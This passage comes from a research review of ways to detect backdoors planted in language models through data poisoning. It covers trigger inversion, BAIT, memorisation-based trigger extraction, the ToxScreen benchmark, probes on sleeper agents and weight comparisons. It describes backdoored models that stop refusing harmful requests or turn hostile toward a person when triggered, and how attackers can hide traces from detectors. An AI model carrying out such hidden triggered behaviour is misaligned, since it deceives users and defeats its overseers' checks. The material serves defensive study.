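The method probably works because it puts the model's own text where a user's message normally goes, which leads the model to write another user message. In the fine-tuning data, 80% of user messages were triggers, so the model often writes a trigger. Hasan and Hossain put realistic poisoning rates at 1% to 3% and warn that the method could be much less effective at those rates. The tester also has to recognise a malicious reply, which was easy here because the models printed fixed labels.

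*ICLScan* is another test that needs only the model's replies. The tester writes a prompt with several examples, a few of which demonstrate a new, made-up backdoor, and checks whether the model copies it. Models that already have a backdoor copy the new one more readily, much as they did when Rachapudi and colleagues trained suspect models on a second backdoor. Hasan and Hossain report that ICLScan separated backdoored from clean models almost perfectly with 10 to 20 queries. But the tester has to know in advance what kind of behaviour the attacker planted.

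### Trigger inversion

The standard way to test a classifier is trigger inversion, which requires access to the weights. For each class, the tester searches for a short addition that makes the model assign that class to every input. In the film-review classifier, a search for the "positive" class should find the rare word, because adding it makes the model label almost any negative review positive. In a clean classifier, the search shouldn't find a short addition with such a strong effect.

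The search for a trigger follows the gradient of the loss, which shows how to change the candidate trigger to make the target class more likely. This suits images, because pixel values can change in small steps. *DISTIL* (2025) runs the search through an image-generating model, so the tester doesn't need clean training images.

A tester searching for a trigger can't change words in small steps, and some words strongly affect the model's output because of their ordinary meaning. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a review towards "positive" even in a clean model. The tester has to exclude such words.

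A model that writes text is harder to test. A sentiment classifier has two possible targets, so the tester can try both, but a backdoor in a chatbot could produce any sentence. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁷ possible answers of seven tokens, or about 3 × 10³¹.

Researchers poisoned a Llama 2 model, then searched for the trigger and the answer together. With all four search methods, the loss swung up and down for 1,000 steps without settling, and the search found neither. In their main tests, the five existing methods they adapted had an average AUROC of 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing.

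### Searching for the answer with BAIT

BAIT searches for the response the attacker planted rather than the trigger. It doesn't need the model's weights, but it does need the probability of each possible next token, which not every service provides.

Suppose the attacker's answer consists of the tokens a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. The training loss on a poisoned example is

−ln p(a₁ | prompt, trigger) − ln p(a₂ | prompt, trigger, a₁) − …

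The second term trains the model to write a₂ after a₁, the third to write a₃ after both, and so on. The model partly retains this behavior on prompts without the trigger, because clean answers rarely begin with a₁ and train it to continue differently. A tester who supplies a₁ can therefore often get the rest of the answer. Shen and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the later tokens keep a high average probability.

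The tester takes 20 clean prompts, adds the same token to the end of each, and looks at how the model continues. After most tokens, the continuations differ because the prompts do. If one token leads to the same sentence whatever the prompt, that sentence is probably the attacker's. With 32,000 tokens and 20 prompts, there are 640,000 starting points, which a computer can check. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), BAIT flags a model when the highest-scoring sentence scores above 0.9.

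Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and six types of attack, and its average AUROC was 0.98. The set included three closed models that they had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. BAIT also scored 1.00 in one round of TrojAI, a long-running backdoor detection competition.

Almost all of this evidence is for backdoors with a fixed answer. BAIT assumes that the first token of the target is enough to bring out the rest, as *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains. *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports that BAIT failed to detect a backdoored model that gave a different harmful answer to each request. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), BAIT also missed backdoors triggered by input length. It would probably also miss a backdoor that only makes a model's opinions more negative, because that has no fixed answer either.

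### LMSanitator and earlier language models

*LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for backdoors in pretrained models that, like the one in *BadPre*, don't depend on the user's task. In the attacks the paper studied, the model represents any text containing the trigger by almost the same vector.

The tester adds a few adjustable vectors to the embeddings of clean sentences. These vectors don't have to match real words, so the tester can change them in small steps. The goal is to move the model's output as far as possible from its normal position while making the outputs for different sentences as similar as possible. If the tester finds vectors that do both, the model probably has a backdoor. The vectors reproduce the trigger's effect but don't identify the trigger.

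Wei and colleagues tested 960 models, half of them clean, and classified 92.8% of them correctly as clean or backdoored. In 42 models with six backdoors each, they found 239 of the 252 backdoors. A single search could easily fail, so they repeated the search from different starting points. On the larger RoBERTa model with one backdoor planted, about one search in 20 succeeded.

If the 7.2% error rate were the same for clean and backdoored models, and 1 model in 1,000 had a backdoor, only about 1.3% of alarms would be correct. The detection tests used single short words as triggers in BERT and RoBERTa, which are much older than today's chatbots. The tester also needed 2,000 clean sentences. The method may not work on chatbots, because a backdoor in a chatbot may not send every triggered prompt to the same point.

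### Getting a model to repeat its poison

Language models memorise some of their training data, and poisoned examples may be especially easy to memorise because they repeat the same trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft present a four-step method that uses this memorisation to look for triggers in a model whose weights they have.

1. The tester gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. They repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model picks words.
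2. They look for pieces of text that keep coming up in the results.
3. They put short sequences from these pieces in front of ordinary prompts and measure how the model reacts internally.
4. They keep the sequences with the strongest reactions as possible triggers.

The third step is to check for three signs of a trigger. While processing the prompt, the model gives the trigger little attention, as if it handled the two separately. Its answers with the trigger differ from those without it. Its next word also becomes more predictable, which lowers the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible next word. If eight words are equally likely, H is 3 bits. If a trigger gives one word a probability of 99% and another the remaining 1%, H is about 0.08 bits. Entropy falls less when the backdoor makes the model write insecure code, because its answers still vary.

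Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 outputs from 12 poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The training examples with the most close matches among these outputs all contained the trigger. The full method recovered working triggers in several kinds of model.

A tester can often activate a backdoor with only part of its trigger. In a Google model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words quite different from the trigger could also activate planted backdoors. This makes it easier to show that a model has a backdoor, but a developer who blocks the string found in testing may not have blocked the attacker's trigger.

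Two later studies cast doubt on the first step. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise, and only one was related to the backdoor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) sampled 2,000 texts from each of several backdoored models and ranked 72,558 words by how much more often they appeared than in the original model's output. The highest-ranked trigger came 2,950th, and its backdoor had the same trigger and fixed reply as one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' tasks.

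Neither study ran all four steps, and both sampled text differently. They suggest that the extraction depends heavily on how the tester samples.

### ToxScreen

Researchers have mostly tested their detectors on backdoors they made themselves, so the results are hard to compare. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides a common set of about 800 backdoored models, built from six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Most of the backdoored models were trained with a poisoning rate of 10%. The tester has the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to worry about, but doesn't have the training data or a clean model for comparison, and doesn't know whether there is a backdoor.

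Each attack aims to make the model stop refusing harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, become strongly negative in tone, or become negative about one person. For each aim and model, the table gives the success rate of the strongest backdoor as a percentage, first with the trigger and then without it.

| Aim | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
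| Stop refusing | 38 / 11 | 22 / 13 | 64 / 1 | 82 / 23 | 79 / 45 | 40 / 0 |
| Call harmful prompts safe | 100 / 13 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 14 | 15 / 1 | 70 / 0 | 96 / 8 |
| Negative tone | 83 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 71 / 1 | 75 / 3 | 8 / 1 |
| Negative about one person | 95 / 0 | 63 / 0 | 92 / 3 | 97 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Some of these backdoors hardly work, and there is no clear pattern across models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama was the easiest model to backdoor so that it stopped refusing, but by far the hardest to backdoor so that it mislabeled harmful prompts. The models also come from different developers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size. Missing a backdoor that succeeds only 5% of the time matters little, so a fair score for a detector has to account for each backdoor's strength.

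### Sweeping the vocabulary

In ToxScreen, the simplest method of finding triggers was also the most successful. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added each one to about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

But they had put the trigger on the list themselves, and they inserted every candidate at the position in the prompt where the trigger had been during training. The result therefore shows that a working trigger often stands out once the tester tries it, but finding the trigger is much harder. A random 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would include a given one-token trigger only 24% of the time.

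The tester could try every token in the vocabulary, which would take 15 million responses at 150 prompts per token. Trying every pair of tokens would take 1.5 trillion.

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran a sweep that took less compute, without adding the trigger as a special candidate. They added each token to three prompts and measured how much the first word of the answer changed compared with the original model. The trigger ranked second in one of six models and no higher than 1,196th in the others. Some of those triggers were topics or strings of several tokens, which a sweep of single tokens can't reproduce.

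A high-scoring token may not be the trigger but a jailbreak, an input that makes even an unpoisoned model break its rules. In ToxScreen's 8-billion-parameter Llama, the typical random token stopped 53% of refusals. In Qwen, 97% of random tokens made the model call harmful prompts safe, so ranking first there doesn't distinguish the trigger from other tokens. In another Qwen model, which the attack had trained to stop refusing, the trigger ranked 345th.

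A tester could still reject these models without identifying the trigger, because a model that breaks its rules when given almost any stray word is faulty.

Gradient-based searches did worse than the simple sweep. Much like trigger inversion, they adjust a short string of tokens step by step to make the unwanted behaviour more likely. Hughes and colleagues tried three, which found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. This is not surprising, because many strings can make a model misbehave and nothing in the search favours the attacker's trigger.

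### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

Hughes and colleagues found a way to separate most triggers from jailbreaks by looking at the weights. They first measure how strongly a model is inclined to refuse a prompt, using a direction *d* in its feature space that corresponds to refusal:

B = h · d

where *h* is the model's internal vector for the prompt. They then ask how closely this refusal score ties the input to the weights. The measure is the mixed second derivative, ∂²B/∂θ∂x, where θ stands for the weights and *x* for the input.

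For example, suppose a model has one weight *w* and one input feature *x*, and B = wx, so the mixed derivative is 1. A jailbreak might lower *x* until the model no longer refuses, but B still equals wx, so the derivative is still 1. A backdoor might instead switch off most of the refusal mechanism when the trigger is present, so that B = 0.2wx and the derivative is 0.2.

In a real model, the derivative is an enormous matrix. Hughes and colleagues use its largest singular value, σ₁, which measures the greatest effect that a small change of a given size in the input can have on the gradient with respect to the weights. Each candidate token *c* gets the ratio

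ρ(c) = σ₁ with the token / σ₁ without it

A low ratio suggests a trigger. Among tokens that produced the unwanted behaviour at least 30% of the time, keeping only those with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

This result is promising, but the method has the same limits as the sweep, because the planted triggers were again among the candidates. Hughes and colleagues don't report how well it works on backdoors whose triggers aren't on the candidate list. They also describe the method with a cutoff of 0.70 but give this result for a cutoff of 0.80.

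### Other signs of tampering

Backdoors barely changed the models' average scores on four standard tests of ability, but scores on one of them, TruthfulQA, moved by up to 10 percentage points. TruthfulQA asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Backdoors that stopped refusals lowered the TruthfulQA score, while those that made the model negative raised it.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that a defender could use such shifts as a warning. But they measured each shift against a copy of the model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, and their tester doesn't have that copy. A tester might instead compare the score with the original model's, but then couldn't tell whether the backdoor or ordinary fine-tuning caused the shift.

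They also tried pruning, which removes parts of the network, to see whether a backdoor would disappear before the model's other abilities did. Removing half of the attention heads cut the success rate of the refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the other main layers cut it to 7%. The pruned models lost about a quarter of their score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which would be too much for most users.

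Backdoors that changed the model's tone were harder to remove. At the same level of pruning, their success rate fell from 46% to about 26%, while the MMLU score fell from 0.58 to 0.44. When Hughes and colleagues removed 90% of the network, the success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, although the models scored no better than chance on MMLU. The backdoor may have survived, or the language model used to judge tone may have rated broken text as negative.

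### Probes that watch the model at work

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. The tester collects activation vectors for two contrasting sets of text and finds a direction *w* that separates them. For a new prompt with activation vector *h*, the score *w · h* shows which set the prompt resembles more.

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried such probes on sleeper agents, the models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to misbehave when a cue appeared in the input. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the probes as accurate at telling normal behaviour from poisoned behaviour, but consider it unrealistic to expect a tester to have prompts that activate the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the probes were built from generic pairs of contrasting texts. They add that the tester still needs a hypothesis about what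 the backdoor does.

A tester can build the probe without the trigger, but the probe can detect the attack only when a prompt contains the trigger. It can therefore help guard a deployed model, since an attacker has to supply the trigger, but it can't show before deployment that a model has no hidden trigger. Even on a triggered prompt, the probe may miss the attack if it looks for the wrong kind of misbehaviour.

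*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Features from a sparse autoencoder separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers knew the trigger when they chose the features, and some features that detected it did not control the language switch.

### Comparing a model with its original

Many people fine-tune public models, so a tester can often download the original and look at what changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. For each weight matrix that writes a layer's results back into the model, their best method calculates

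ΔW = W_suspect − W_original = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

A singular value decomposition splits the change that fine-tuning made to a weight matrix into separate parts, ordered from largest to smallest. If *m* is the activity entering the matrix, the first part adds σ₁(v₁ · m)u₁ to the model's internal vector. On an ordinary prompt, v₁ · m may be close to zero, so the backdoor has almost no effect. But the direction u₁ is always in the weights, so the tester can read it without the trigger. The J++-lens translates u₁ into words by estimating how moving the internal vector in that direction would change the model's output.

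Researchers planted five backdoors in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. One made the model repeat a fixed reply, two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it critical of a well-known businessman. They trained the harmful-request backdoor in two ways and made a second version of every model that left less trace on ordinary text, which gave 12 models. In 11 of them, a word naming the behaviour ranked among the first ten of 72,558 words.

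An attacker who expects the comparison can evade it, but not every version at once. The table shows the rank of the first whale-related word for one backdoor under three kinds of comparison.

| What the tester compares | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to leave less trace on ordinary text | Weights rearranged | Only input-reading weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
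| Internal activity | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

(The first two rows use the J++-lens. Rearranging the weights leaves the model's answers exactly the same.)

Comparing output probabilities is the simplest method, and it does as well as the others unless the attacker hides the traces. Comparing weights still works in that case but fails when the attacker rearranges the weights. A tester should therefore use at least two kinds of comparison. An attacker could also try to combine these ways of hiding, which Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test.

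These ranks are not enough to detect a backdoor. The researchers knew to look for whales, but a real tester would have to read the lists and decide which words were suspicious. Someone might also fine-tune a model to talk about whales for a good reason. To check for such false alarms, the researchers trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. For most backdoors, the telltale words did not rank high in the control. For harmful requests with a LoRA adapter, they ranked as high as in the backdoored model, so the comparison showed only that fine-tuning affected refusals.

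The same study searched for triggers by checking which words the changed weights responded to. The trigger, or a word from its topic, ranked first or second in four of six models. In the other two, words from the implanted answer came first. But the triggers also ranked high in the controls, because those models had seen the same prompts, so the tester still has to try each candidate and see whether it changes the answers.

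### Topics, styles and small amounts of poison

Most of these methods are suited to a short fixed trigger, because a sweep can include it, a model may repeat it word for word, and a tester can insert it into any prompt. A topic used as a trigger is harder to test for because it can be worded in countless ways.

In one ToxScreen model, Hughes and colleagues trained the backdoor on several ways of referring to one US president. The names of two other presidents also activated it up to 97% of the time. A tester might therefore find a related name quite easily, but could not tell from it which person the attacker had chosen. The benchmark also includes a backdoor triggered by a writing style. No single token contains a style, so a sweep of the vocabulary is unlikely to find the trigger.

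Hughes and colleagues considered the backdoor against one person the stealthiest because the prompt contains nothing unusual. A tester who guesses the target can expose it with a few questions, but few would think to ask about every public figure. They consider triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation the most dangerous, but did not test them.

Methods that look for the behaviour instead of the trigger seem to work better. When Petrowitsch and colleagues made classical music the trigger for talking about whales, comparing the weights ranked a whale-related word fourth. The backdoor against the businessman was the only ordinary case in which no related word ranked in the top ten, and a critical word ranked 20th. In the version trained to leave less trace, a critical word ranked first.

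The amount of poison may matter even more than the kind of trigger. Poisoned examples made up 80% of the data in the self-feeding experiment, 20% to 50% in the model comparison, and usually 10% in ToxScreen, where the lowest rate was 1%. Souly and colleagues planted working backdoors with about 0.1%. Hughes and colleagues cite earlier work showing that detection depends strongly on how heavily the attacker poisons the model. The published detection results may therefore overstate how well these methods would work against a realistic attack.

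When comparing weights, Petrowitsch and colleagues examined only the four largest directions of change in each matrix. In their models, the backdoor accounted for much of what fine-tuning had taught, so it appeared among those four. If a company fine-tuned a model on 100,000 useful examples and 100 poisoned ones, the four largest changes might all come from the useful examples, and the comparison could miss the backdoor.
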